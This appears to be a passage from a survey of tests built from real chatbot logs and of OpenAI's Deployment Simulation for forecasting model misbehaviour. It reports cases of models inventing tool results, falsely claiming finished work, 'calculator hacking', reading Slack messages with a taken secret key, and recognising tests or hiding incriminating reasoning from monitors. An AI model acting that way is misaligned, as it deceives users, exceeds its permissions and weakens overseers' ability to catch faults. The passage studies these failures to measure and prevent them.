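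Tests also differ in what they take from the log. WildBench and Arena-Hard-Auto take users' prompts and add their own grading. *Conv-to-Bench* (dos Santos, Castro and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on programming, merges a user's messages into one request and turns later corrections into requirements. For ExpectBench, *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the first message and uses the later ones to work out what the user had hoped for. For WildToolBench, Yu and colleagues take only patterns of behaviour from private logs and build new tasks around them.

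| Test | What it takes from the log | Size | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | prompts from one-turn conversations in Chatbot Arena | 500 prompts | a judge model compares each reply with a reference model's |
| WildBench | prompts from WildChat, with up to four earlier turns | 1,024 tasks | a judge model uses a checklist that models wrote from the prompt |
| Conv-to-Bench | coding conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 387 requests | a judge model answers 2,851 yes-or-no questions |
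| ExpectBench | first messages from WildChat, and wishes from later ones | 12,000 cases | a judge model scores each wish from 1 to 5 |
| WildToolBench | patterns of behaviour from private logs | 256 conversations with four tasks each | a program checks the tool calls |

### Sampling and cleaning

The Conv-to-Bench paper gives the number of conversations left after each step, so it shows well how much a test discards on the way:

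| Step | Left |
|---|---|
| All conversations in the two logs | about 2,000,000 |
| English, not toxic, and in a topic group that looks like programming | 56,680 |
| Random sample, half from each log | 1,000 |
| First message is about programming | 545 |
| Request is clear and complete | 387 |

The first step is to choose a sample of conversations. Conv-to-Bench draws whole sessions instead of messages, which favours single questions. It also uses only the first message to decide what a conversation is about, so it would leave out a session that starts with a question about running a shop and turns to code in the third turn.

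Next, the tester removes personal data, but this can make a request unusable. One message in the logs reads "Write a NAME_2 page using NAME_1.js for the front-end", probably because an automatic filter mistook the names of programming tools for people's names. No model could do this task, so dos Santos and colleagues dropped it. If a filter regularly makes this mistake, requests that mention certain tools will be missing from the test. Replacing each name with a realistic invented one keeps more requests usable, though someone has to check that the replacement makes sense.

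Removing duplicate requests is necessary when a program has sent the same template thousands of times. But if a thousand people ask nearly the same question, keeping only one copy makes a common need look rare. A user who repeats a request within half an hour may also be retrying after a bad reply, and deleting the repeat removes evidence of that failure. It is safer to keep one copy for the test and record how many people sent it and whether anyone had to send it twice.

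### Typical cases or difficult ones?

Sorting the conversations by task lets the tester control the mixture. An equal number from each group gives reliable results for rare tasks, but the overall average then no longer describes ordinary use. Weights can correct this. If group g makes up a share w of real use and the model scores s on it, the estimate for real use is

S = Σ w_g s_g

Suppose 80% of requests to a service are simple look-ups, which a model gets right 95% of the time, and 20% are longer jobs, which it gets right 50% of the time. Weighted by share of requests, the model's score is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86. On a test set with equal numbers of each and no weights, it would score 72.5.

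Arena-Hard-Auto and WildBench both favor difficult tasks, and neither uses weights to correct for this. Choosing hard tasks helps rank models, but it makes the scores useless for estimating how often users will see a failure. Li and colleagues also object that WildBench's tasks are hard in content but straightforward to answer, and that more than 70% of them have only one turn.

MixEval replaces each real web question with a similar benchmark item. This keeps the mixture of topics from real use, but doesn't preserve how people worded their questions or which details they left out.

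Filtering tends to remove vague requests. In Conv-to-Bench, a model rejected any request that an assistant couldn't answer well from the text alone, such as one for Python code for "the best virtual assistant possible". The final filter removed 158 of the 545 programming conversations (29%) for this reason and others, such as missing files. Vague requests are hard to grade, but they are one of the main differences between real use and benchmarks. A tester can keep them by changing what counts as success. In the example above, a good reply might ask what the virtual assistant should do, or build something small and state the assumptions.

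### Where to cut

The cut is the point where the recorded assistant stops and the tested model takes over. The prefix is everything before the cut, including the user message the model must answer.

Cutting a conversation at the first message, as in ExpectBench, gives the model no history, so the test can't measure context carryover. The last message is often "thanks" or a request that the user gave up on. Cutting just before the user complained selects only known failures of the original model. This makes a new model with different weaknesses look better than it is, because the test leaves out cases where the old model did well and the new one fails. Choosing a user message at random from each session avoids this bias, and the tester can still report separately on the cases that led to a complaint.

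Conv-to-Bench merges the user's requests from a conversation into one complete message for the tested model, instead of cutting the conversation off at some turn. The result is a single-turn benchmark made from multi-turn conversations. The merged request is supposed to include the user's later clarifications, but some may be missing because the published instructions for the model that writes it specify only the user's "original request".

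### Writing and checking the grading standard

A checklist splits a vague judgement into questions that a judge model can answer one at a time. If a model writes the checklist from the prompt, as in WildBench, the questions reflect that model's interpretation of what the user wants. A checklist based on the user's later messages is more likely to reflect what the user actually wants, but a model still has to interpret those messages and can get them wrong.

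In one Conv-to-Bench example, the user wants a simple program for planning database queries and says that only basic selection and filtering need to work. To pass one checklist item, the program must explicitly exclude sorting and pagination. The merged request mentions neither and doesn't forbid extra features, so a better program that supported them would fail this item.

People should catch such mistakes, but the human check in Conv-to-Bench tested the judge model's assessments of code instead. Experts read code samples, decided whether each one met a given requirement, and compared their verdicts with the judge model's on 488 items. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.705, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This supports the judge model's assessments of the code, but it doesn't show that the requirements were fair. To check that,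 people would need to read the conversation and decide whether the user wanted each requirement.

dos Santos and colleagues instead checked their test against BigCodeBench, a set of coding tasks that 20 authors spent a year building. With Gemini as the judge, both tests put six small models in exactly the same order, a rank correlation of 1.000. The code prompts from Arena-Hard-Auto reached 0.943. With six models, that difference is a single swap between neighbours, since 1 − (6 × 2)/(6 × 35) = 0.943.

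This is a good result if the goal is a cheap replacement for BigCodeBench, but it is much weaker evidence that the test is realistic. BigCodeBench also consists of complete requests, so a test that captured what is different about real sessions might well rank models differently. Only 256 of the 2,851 checklist items came from users' feedback, and adding them didn't consistently bring the ranking closer to BigCodeBench's. The researchers conclude that feedback is too noisy to be a stable basis for a test. They may be right, but agreement with a single-turn benchmark can't show whether feedback helps to measure what users want.

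### A coding session cut at turn three

Suppose a volunteer at a food bank asks an assistant for a Python script that adds up donations by donor from a spreadsheet file. In the second turn, she says the amounts start with pound signs. In the third, she asks for the script to save the totals to a file, largest first.

The original assistant writes a script that saves the totals under the input file's name, overwriting the user's records. It also adds a menu for choosing the sort order. In the fourth turn, she says her donation records are gone. In the fifth, she asks the assistant to remove the menu and mentions that "J. Okafor" and "Joy Okafor" are the same person. In the sixth, she asks for the script to email each donor a thank-you.

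The tester cuts the session at turn three. A new model sees the first two turns and the third user message, and writes its own reply. Her first three messages give four requirements: the script must add up donations by donor, handle the pound signs, save the totals to a file and put the largest first. The later messages suggest four more:

| Later message | Possible requirement | Could a model have known at turn three? | Decision |
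|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 4: the donations have gone | Leave the input file unchanged | Yes, because she obviously needs her records | Keep |
| Turn 5: remove the menu | Have no menu | Yes, because she never asked for one | Reword as "add no features she didn't ask for" |
| Turn 5: two names are one person | Combine the two names | No | Drop |
| Turn 6: send thank-you emails | Send the emails | No, because it is a new task | Drop |

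If the tester kept all four as they stand, the checklist would have eight items, and a model that did everything right at turn three could pass only six of them, for a score of 75%. The item about the menu would be too easy. The user complained only because the original assistant added a menu, and almost any other model would pass. A model that adds some other feature she didn't want would also fail the reworded version.

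The dropped requirements can go into other test cases. If the tester cuts the session at turn five, the prefix includes the fact about the two names, so the model can fairly lose a point for ignoring it. The emails belong in a case cut at turn six.

The third column is the hardest to fill in, because a requirement seems obvious to anyone who has read what happened next. Two people who have seen only the prefix could mark each possible requirement as necessary, desirable or impossible to know. Mixing in a few invented requirements would show whether they accept everything. They should also look for reasonable replies that would fail the checklist. For example, a model that asks what to call the new file before writing the script would fail every item about the code.

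### Could any model have known what users wanted?

ExpectBench has the same problem on a large scale. Li and colleagues selected 12,000 first messages in nine languages from 4.8 million WildChat conversations, half for training and half for testing. A model read each user's follow-ups and listed what the user had wanted but not received from the first reply. This gave 34,876 expectations, an average of 2.91 per case. The researchers removed follow-ups that were vague, changed the topic or only acknowledged the answer.

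GPT-4o scored highest of the six models tested, averaging 2.72 out of 5. The other five, all small and open, averaged between 2.00 and 2.69. GPT-4o was also the judge, and its scores agreed reasonably well with those of four people on a sample of 283 expectations (a kappa of 0.626).

In a second experiment, the models read the first message and predicted what the user would want. Even when allowed ten guesses, the best model identified only about 40% of a user's actual expectations on average. Li and colleagues conclude that models satisfy users poorly mainly because they don't understand what users expect.

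The results could also be explained by many of the expectations being impossible to infer from the users' messages. Some users may have formed a new wish only after reading the first reply, or wanted something their message didn't hint at. The scores offer some support for this explanation. GPT-4o beat the best small model by only 0.03 points, and the gap would probably be larger if success depended mostly on skill. Training an add-on to represent users' expectations also helped only a little, raising Llama-3.1-8B's score from 2.17 to 2.37 and Mistral-7B's from 2.39 to 2.50.

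To help settle the question, people who write or program for a living could read only the first messages and make ten guesses each. Their coverage would give a rough idea of how much anyone can foresee. Coverage of 80% would mean that the models could do much better, while 45% would mean that they are already close to the limit.

The selection also lowers the scores. Each expectation records something that an earlier OpenAI model left out, so the test excludes everything that model got right. It also excludes users who were satisfied with the first reply and left. GPT-4o's score of 2.72 therefore applies to cases where users followed up, not to how well it satisfies the average user.

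### New tasks built from patterns of behaviour

WildToolBench uses newly written tasks, which avoids the problem of interpreting a stranger's wishes. Yu and colleagues found three user habits in their logs that make it hard for an assistant to use online tools. Users combine several simple requests in one message, leave out information they gave earlier, and switch between tasks, questions and small talk. Models then wrote conversations with these features, using about 1,600 publicly available tools, and people checked and labelled every tool call.

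Because the researchers know what each invented user wants, they can grade strictly but fairly. If a user asks for a slide about popular films along with some other research, the assistant can do parts of the job in several orders. The researchers list every valid order, and a program checks the model's calls against the list.

None of the 57 models got all four tasks right in more than 15% of the conversations, a low figure that partly reflects how strict it is to require four correct answers. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, got 61% of the individual tasks right. If its successes were independent, it would complete all four in 0.61⁴, or about 14%, of conversations, which is close to its actual 14.5%. The drop in accuracy over a conversation is more informative. The same model got 78% of first tasks right and 50% of fourth tasks, though later tasks may be harder because they depend more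 on earlier information. The newest models in the published results, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025.

WildToolBench includes patterns found in real conversations, but not at the rates at which they occur in real use. Every conversation in it has information hidden in earlier turns and changes in the type of instruction, and the four types of task appear in roughly equal numbers. One type can only be solved by asking the user for clarification. The average score would be misleading for a service where few requests need clarification, but the service could reweight the results using frequencies from its own logs.

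### Users' reactions as evidence of failure

These methods all look for requirements that someone can write down in advance. Logs can also show failures that nobody had thought to test for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI searches for such failures in ChatGPT conversations that users have allowed it to use. A judge model finds conversations where the user's mood worsens, then assesses whether the assistant did something that might have caused it. Another step groups the problems by theme.

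Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Some of the problems would be hard to find any other way. In one conversation, the assistant repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. In another, it ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue, though each reply would probably have passed a test by itself.

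Sheahan doesn't give the rates behind "twice as likely". They could be 60% and 30%, or 2% and 1%. In the second case, nearly all the flagged conversations would contain no violation. Even a good signal may miss most failures. If the mood got worse in 10% of conversations, and these were twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they would account for only about 18% of the conversations with violations. The rest would involve users who didn't notice, didn't mind or didn't say. A log of complaints is therefore useful for finding new kinds of failure, but not for measuring how common they are.

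One of the examples shows how to turn a complaint into a fair test. A user asked for an Excel macro to delete data under certain conditions, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. The assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows, without a warning or a backup, and the user lost all the data. A tester could cut the conversation just before the macro and require the next reply to either ask which meaning the user intended or choose a version the user can undo. A model can do either without guessing correctly, and both help the user whichever meaning they intended. Requiring code that deletes only the cells would be unfair, because the message allowed both readings.

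### Does LifeVal draw on observed use?

*LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's test of everyday jobs such as finding childcare or moving flat, draws on observed use for its context but not for its tasks. The kinds of task come from surveys of how people spend their time and from a new survey that asked 3,837 people in the United States what they would pay for a perfect digital assistant. Yang, Proehl and colleagues argue that usage data covers only what people already ask for, and that people are slow to try what new models can do. This is a fair objection to every test in the table above, because logs leave out requests that people didn't think worth making at the time.

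People then wrote 169 tasks for LifeVal. The writer of each task had done it several times in real life and lived with the results for over a year. The requests are synthetic, but each comes with the writer's own past ChatGPT conversations and memories, with personal details replaced by invented ones. The model has to search this history for whatever matters to the task. The writers also wrote the grading rubrics, so nobody had to infer a stranger's wishes from later messages. At least three people reviewed each task, one of them partly to make sure it was difficult enough, so LifeVal selects for difficulty too.

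GPT-5.6 does the grading and gives no credit if a model cheats by using hidden parts of the test software. The average score rose from 49.3% for GPT-5.2 to 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Park (2026), *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a Korean forum post with figures from OpenAI's charts. Rubrics give partial credit, so a score of 80.6% doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra finished four tasks out of five. The most persistent failure was incorrect information or advice, and Yang and colleagues report that models often missed important facts in the personal conversations.

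LifeVal is closer than most tests to real use of an assistant that already knows its user. But each request states clearly what the writer wants, so LifeVal doesn't test what happens when a user starts with an incomplete request and works out the rest during the conversation.

### Leakage and ageing

A test item leaks when it ends up in a model's training data, because the model may then reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. Tests built from public logs are especially likely to leak, because developers often train models on those logs. Graf and colleagues, for example, trained Olmo on conversations built around WildChat prompts. If a tester cuts a logged session at turn three and uses the later turns to write a checklist, the model's training data may already include the whole session, so keeping the checklist secret doesn't prevent the leak. Invented tasks like those in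 WildToolBench aren't in any log, but they can leak too once somebody publishes them.

A tester can look for signs that old test cases leaked into a model's training data by collecting new cases from the same service after the training ended and comparing the model's scores on the two sets. A much higher score on the old cases suggests leakage, provided that other models, trained before either set existed, score about equally on both.

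Private logs give better protection. Park found no public copy of the LifeVal tasks and points out that outsiders therefore can't reproduce the scores or test other companies' models. But a private test can influence training without leaking. OpenAI used LifeVal for a year to track its models and decide what to improve, so part of the rise in scores may reflect work on the kinds of task that LifeVal contains. That work may also have helped users, but it would take an outside test to show how far the improvement extends.

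Tests built from logs also go out of date. A request about a programming library may refer to a version that nobody uses any more, and the answer to a question about current prices changes. LifeVal partly avoids this by running most tasks on simulated websites, but its stored copy of the web can still change between runs. The tasks that WildBench kept were difficult for the models of 2024 but may be easier for newer ones. The grading standard also goes out of date, though this is harder to notice. Requirements based on complaints about an old model test for that model's faults, such as the food bank's unwanted menu, but a new model may annoy people in ways that no requirement covers.

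The usual answer is to renew the test regularly. MixEval is designed to repeat its matching with a new batch of web questions. This updates the mixture of topics, but the items still come from older public benchmarks that models may have seen. A company with its own logs can do better by drawing a new sample every few months and keeping it private while it is in use. If users have agreed, the company can then publish the old sample so that outsiders can check its quality.

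Each new batch will be slightly easier or harder than the last, so the tester needs to run some unchanged models on both. Suppose an unchanged open model scores 70 on the spring batch and 62 on the autumn batch. An assistant that scored 68 and then 66 has probably improved, even though its score fell.

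## Can replaying real conversations predict how a new model will behave?

To estimate how often a new model will misbehave, a tester can give it a large random sample of recorded conversations and count the replies that break a known rule, for example by claiming to have finished work that the model never did. Test cases made from recorded conversations usually need someone to write down what a good reply must contain, but this method doesn't. OpenAI calls it Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the method's forecasts with how four OpenAI models behaved after public release.

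### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and GPT-5.4 is nearly ready. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2. They delete GPT-5.2's reply to each chosen message and everything after it. GPT-5.4 then writes a new reply to the remaining conversation.

A grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are misalignment, or behaviour the developers didn't intend, such as inventing search results. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that the grader flags, so 20 flagged replies out of 200,000 give a forecast of 10 per 100,000. A separate automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. After the release, the researchers run the same grader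 on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software removed identifying details first. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so the forecasts don't cover those. They didn't select the remaining conversations for difficulty or clear wording, so vague requests appear as often as people send them.

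### How many replies does it take to see a rare failure?

Suppose a model fails in one reply out of 10,000, so p = 0.0001. If the replies are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n replies is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs in a fraction p of replies, a test needs n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) replies, or about 3/p when p is small. For a failure that occurs in 0.01% of replies, that is about 30,000 replies. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the same rule for a rarer failure, with 100,000 replies needed for a 95% chance of seeing one that occurs in 0.003% of replies.

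Seeing a failure once is much easier than measuring how common it is. The typical error of the estimated rate, as a share of the rate itself, is about 1/√(np):

| Replies | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none | Typical error in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 10 | under 0.01% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

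These figures assume a perfect grader. If the grader catches only half the failures, the tester needs 60,000 replies for the same 95% chance. If it also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, false alarms will outnumber the real failures it catches.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit in these experiments at one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the results, but they still recommend tests written to provoke rare and severe failures.

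### Did the forecasts point the right way?

A company about to release a model may mostly want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. The researchers compared their forecasts with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used this set in its safety reports.

In 13 cases, the real rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). The cases span three successive releases after GPT-5, namely GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Only four cases are from GPT-5.4, of which Deployment Simulation predicted all four correctly and Challenging Prompts two. The researchers made the forecasts for the two earlier releases after those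 models were already out.

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were in one category, extremism. No model failed any of those prompts, so they predicted no direction, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. This is a weakness of using a small set of difficult prompts, but the 54% score doesn't mean the prompts predicted the wrong direction about half the time. With the smaller changes included, the lead was much narrower, at 20 to 16 out of 27.

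### How far off were the predicted rates?

Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts were much worse. The table gives a selection for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
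|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was almost exactly right about the threefold rise in false claims about tools. It was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search.

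The simplest forecast is that nothing will change. On the statistical score the researchers chose in advance, Deployment Simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. It had a smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where accuracy matters more, and in only 3 of the 9 more stable ones. But nobody knows before a release which categories will change.

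The timing also weakens the evidence a little. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The March forecasts beat Challenging Prompts by a margin that chance could explain (p = 0.13). The April forecasts beat it more convincingly, but the researchers later found a mistake that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. With the mistake corrected, the result is borderline (p = 0.047).

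### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the test software doesn't work like the real service. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations from after the release. This removed the first cause, so any remaining error had to come mainly from the software. Most of the largest errors remained. If the software had worked exactly like the real service, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

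Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the program that ran the model in the test and the one that ran it in ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. The team also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. More recent conversations might therefore give better forecasts, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks make the comparison less clear.

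OpenAI now also replays each set of conversations with the old model and compares the two simulations, so that any bias they share cancels out. For harassment, the replay gave 37.6 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54, which is much closer to 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, however, the same calculation gives 81, which is further from the real rate of 110 than the direct forecast of 92.

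OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this comparison to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol will behave. It predicts that disallowed sexual content will rise from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07%, a 40% increase, and that false claims of finished work will fall by about 30%. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. One of the method's main advantages is that anyone can check a forecast after release, so OpenAI would need to keep the old version of the simulation running until the forecast has been checked.

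### A failure that nobody had listed

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT during the period they studied. When they later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found the behaviour, so it would have caught the problem if they had run it before the real release. But this is only one failure, and a fairly common one, so it is weak evidence that an audit will find others.

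The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about 1 in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the audit would detect anything that appears at least ten times among 700,000 conversations, which they haven't shown. OpenAI's pre-release audit of the simulated GPT-5.6 Sol also found no new kinds.

### Can the model tell that it is a test?

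Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. A model that behaves well only because it has noticed the test will behave differently with real users. OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests. Replayed conversations should be harder to recognize as tests, since real people wrote the requests.

Williams and colleagues showed a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from every group of traditional tests. Traditional tests were usually recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". In some of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests, users were trying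 it out or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for metagaming, or reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the reply. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of conversations from two groups of alignment tests. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

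In this comparison, GPT-5.2 replayed its own past conversations. Before a release, the replayed conversations come from an older model, whose style might look odd to the new one. These results can't show whether that makes a replay easier to recognise.

### Replaying work that uses tools

The files a coding agent used may have changed by the time a tester replays its work. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

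OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, this simulator generates a plausible result. It can consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and online services that it can read but not change. It can also run many commands in the copied code and return the real results.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. They showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all the extra help, the judge chose it 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

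Some evidence suggests that these forecasts are accurate. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would perform highly unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use of the model, it found an increase of similar size. However, some of the replayed tasks came from people using an almost finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have made the prediction easier.

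The latest published use of replay tested a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. The model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without permission.

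The possibility of a test also came up in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of these replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Replays are therefore sometimes easier to recognise than they were for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. The monitor relies on that reasoning, so it may have missed some misbehaviour, which would make the improvement look larger than it is.

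### Can public conversations replace private ones?

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can download WildChat's conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to regenerate the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts of how often the models would misbehave were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

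Replaying WildChat conversations predicts a new model's behavior better than one might expect, given that the conversations are two or three years old. It brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the chatbot in the original conversations did not do this. Sheahan and Carroll tested five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a problem has doubled in frequency.

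The forecasts were worst for six categories of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains little tool use and few longer tasks. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

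Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, which helps a grader decide whether a false statement was deliberate. In Sheahan and Carroll's study, hiding the chain of thought from the grader raised the average error on misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment in invented conversations, and the two methods agreed on which model ranked higher in 53 of 55 pairs. Both methods may measure how well a model follows instructions and avoids ordinary mistakes more than they measure the severe failures that Petri targets. An OpenAI judge might also favour OpenAI's models. They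 got nearly the same order with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. OpenAI checked its own models' scores against real traffic, but only the other companies could do that for their models.

### The conversation that the new model would have had

Deployment Simulation gives the new model a fixed conversation history, in which the user's later messages respond to an older model's replies. The test ends after the new model writes one reply.

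Suppose a man asks an assistant to compare the prices of three removal firms. The old model replies that it will collect quotes in the background and report back in an hour, which it can't do. An hour later, he asks whether the quotes are ready. If the tester replays the conversation up to this point, the new model has to respond to a promise that the old model made. It might admit that nothing has been happening and offer to search now, and the grader would find no fault.

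After its release, the new model might handle the first request differently. It might search at once and list three firms' prices, one of which it made up. The man picks the firm with the made-up price because it is the cheapest, and asks for an email accepting the quote. The new model then includes the made-up price in the email.

A replay that stops after the man's first message could reveal the invented price, but no replay of this conversation could reveal the email, because he never asked for one in the recording. A longer replay would also include his question about the missing quotes, which he would have had no reason to ask the new model.

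OpenAI has some evidence that replaying an older model's conversations, rather than the new model's own, makes little difference to its forecasts. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at fairly similar rates whether it replayed GPT-5.2's conversations or its own, and the rates differed by no more than about 2.5-fold in any category. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement, though they give no figures.

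This evidence covers successive models from one company, which probably lead users through fairly similar conversations. A new model that asked several questions before answering would get different messages from its users, so old recordings would predict its behavior less well. In a separate account of its long-running models, OpenAI itself writes that a test should match real use in the length of the work as well as the type.

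A failure rate per reply also can't show how failures are spread over conversations. Suppose a model fails in 1 of every 1,000 replies and every conversation has ten replies. If each failure occurs in a different conversation, 1% of conversations contain one. If the model fails ten times in a row whenever it goes wrong, only 0.1% of conversations are affected, but those users get a failure in every reply. Replaying one reply from each conversation gives the same failure rate in both cases. Telling them apart before release requires letting the new model continue past its first reply, with a person or a simulated user answering it.

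### Continuing conversations that had already gone wrong

Some tests deliberately use a conversation history written by another model. Anthropic takes real conversations about suicide or self-harm that users shared through its feedback button and has a newer Claude model continue them partway through. Older Claude models wrote the earlier replies and sometimes handled the situation badly. The new model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes changing course harder.

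The table compares this with two tests that start from scratch. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the model responded appropriately.

| Model | One message with clear risk | New multi-turn conversation | Continued older conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |

All three models score almost the same on single messages, but on continued conversations Opus 4.1 is 55 points behind Opus 4.5. The columns use different cases, so the drop between columns doesn't measure the effect of the conversation history alone. Opus 4.5 did slightly better on the continued conversations than on the new ones.

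The continuation test measures whether a model can recover from an earlier model's mistakes. Anthropic says it doesn't measure how likely Claude is to respond well from the start of a conversation. A fresh conversation can't test recovery if the new model avoids the mistake. Real users can still make a new model continue from an older model's mistakes, for instance by reopening an old conversation after the company has replaced the model.

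Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. These figures are harder to interpret because Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations, without selecting those where Claude had behaved badly, so some may have needed no correction. Anthropic attributes Haiku 4.5's higher score to training that made it push back more, sometimes so much that users find it excessive.

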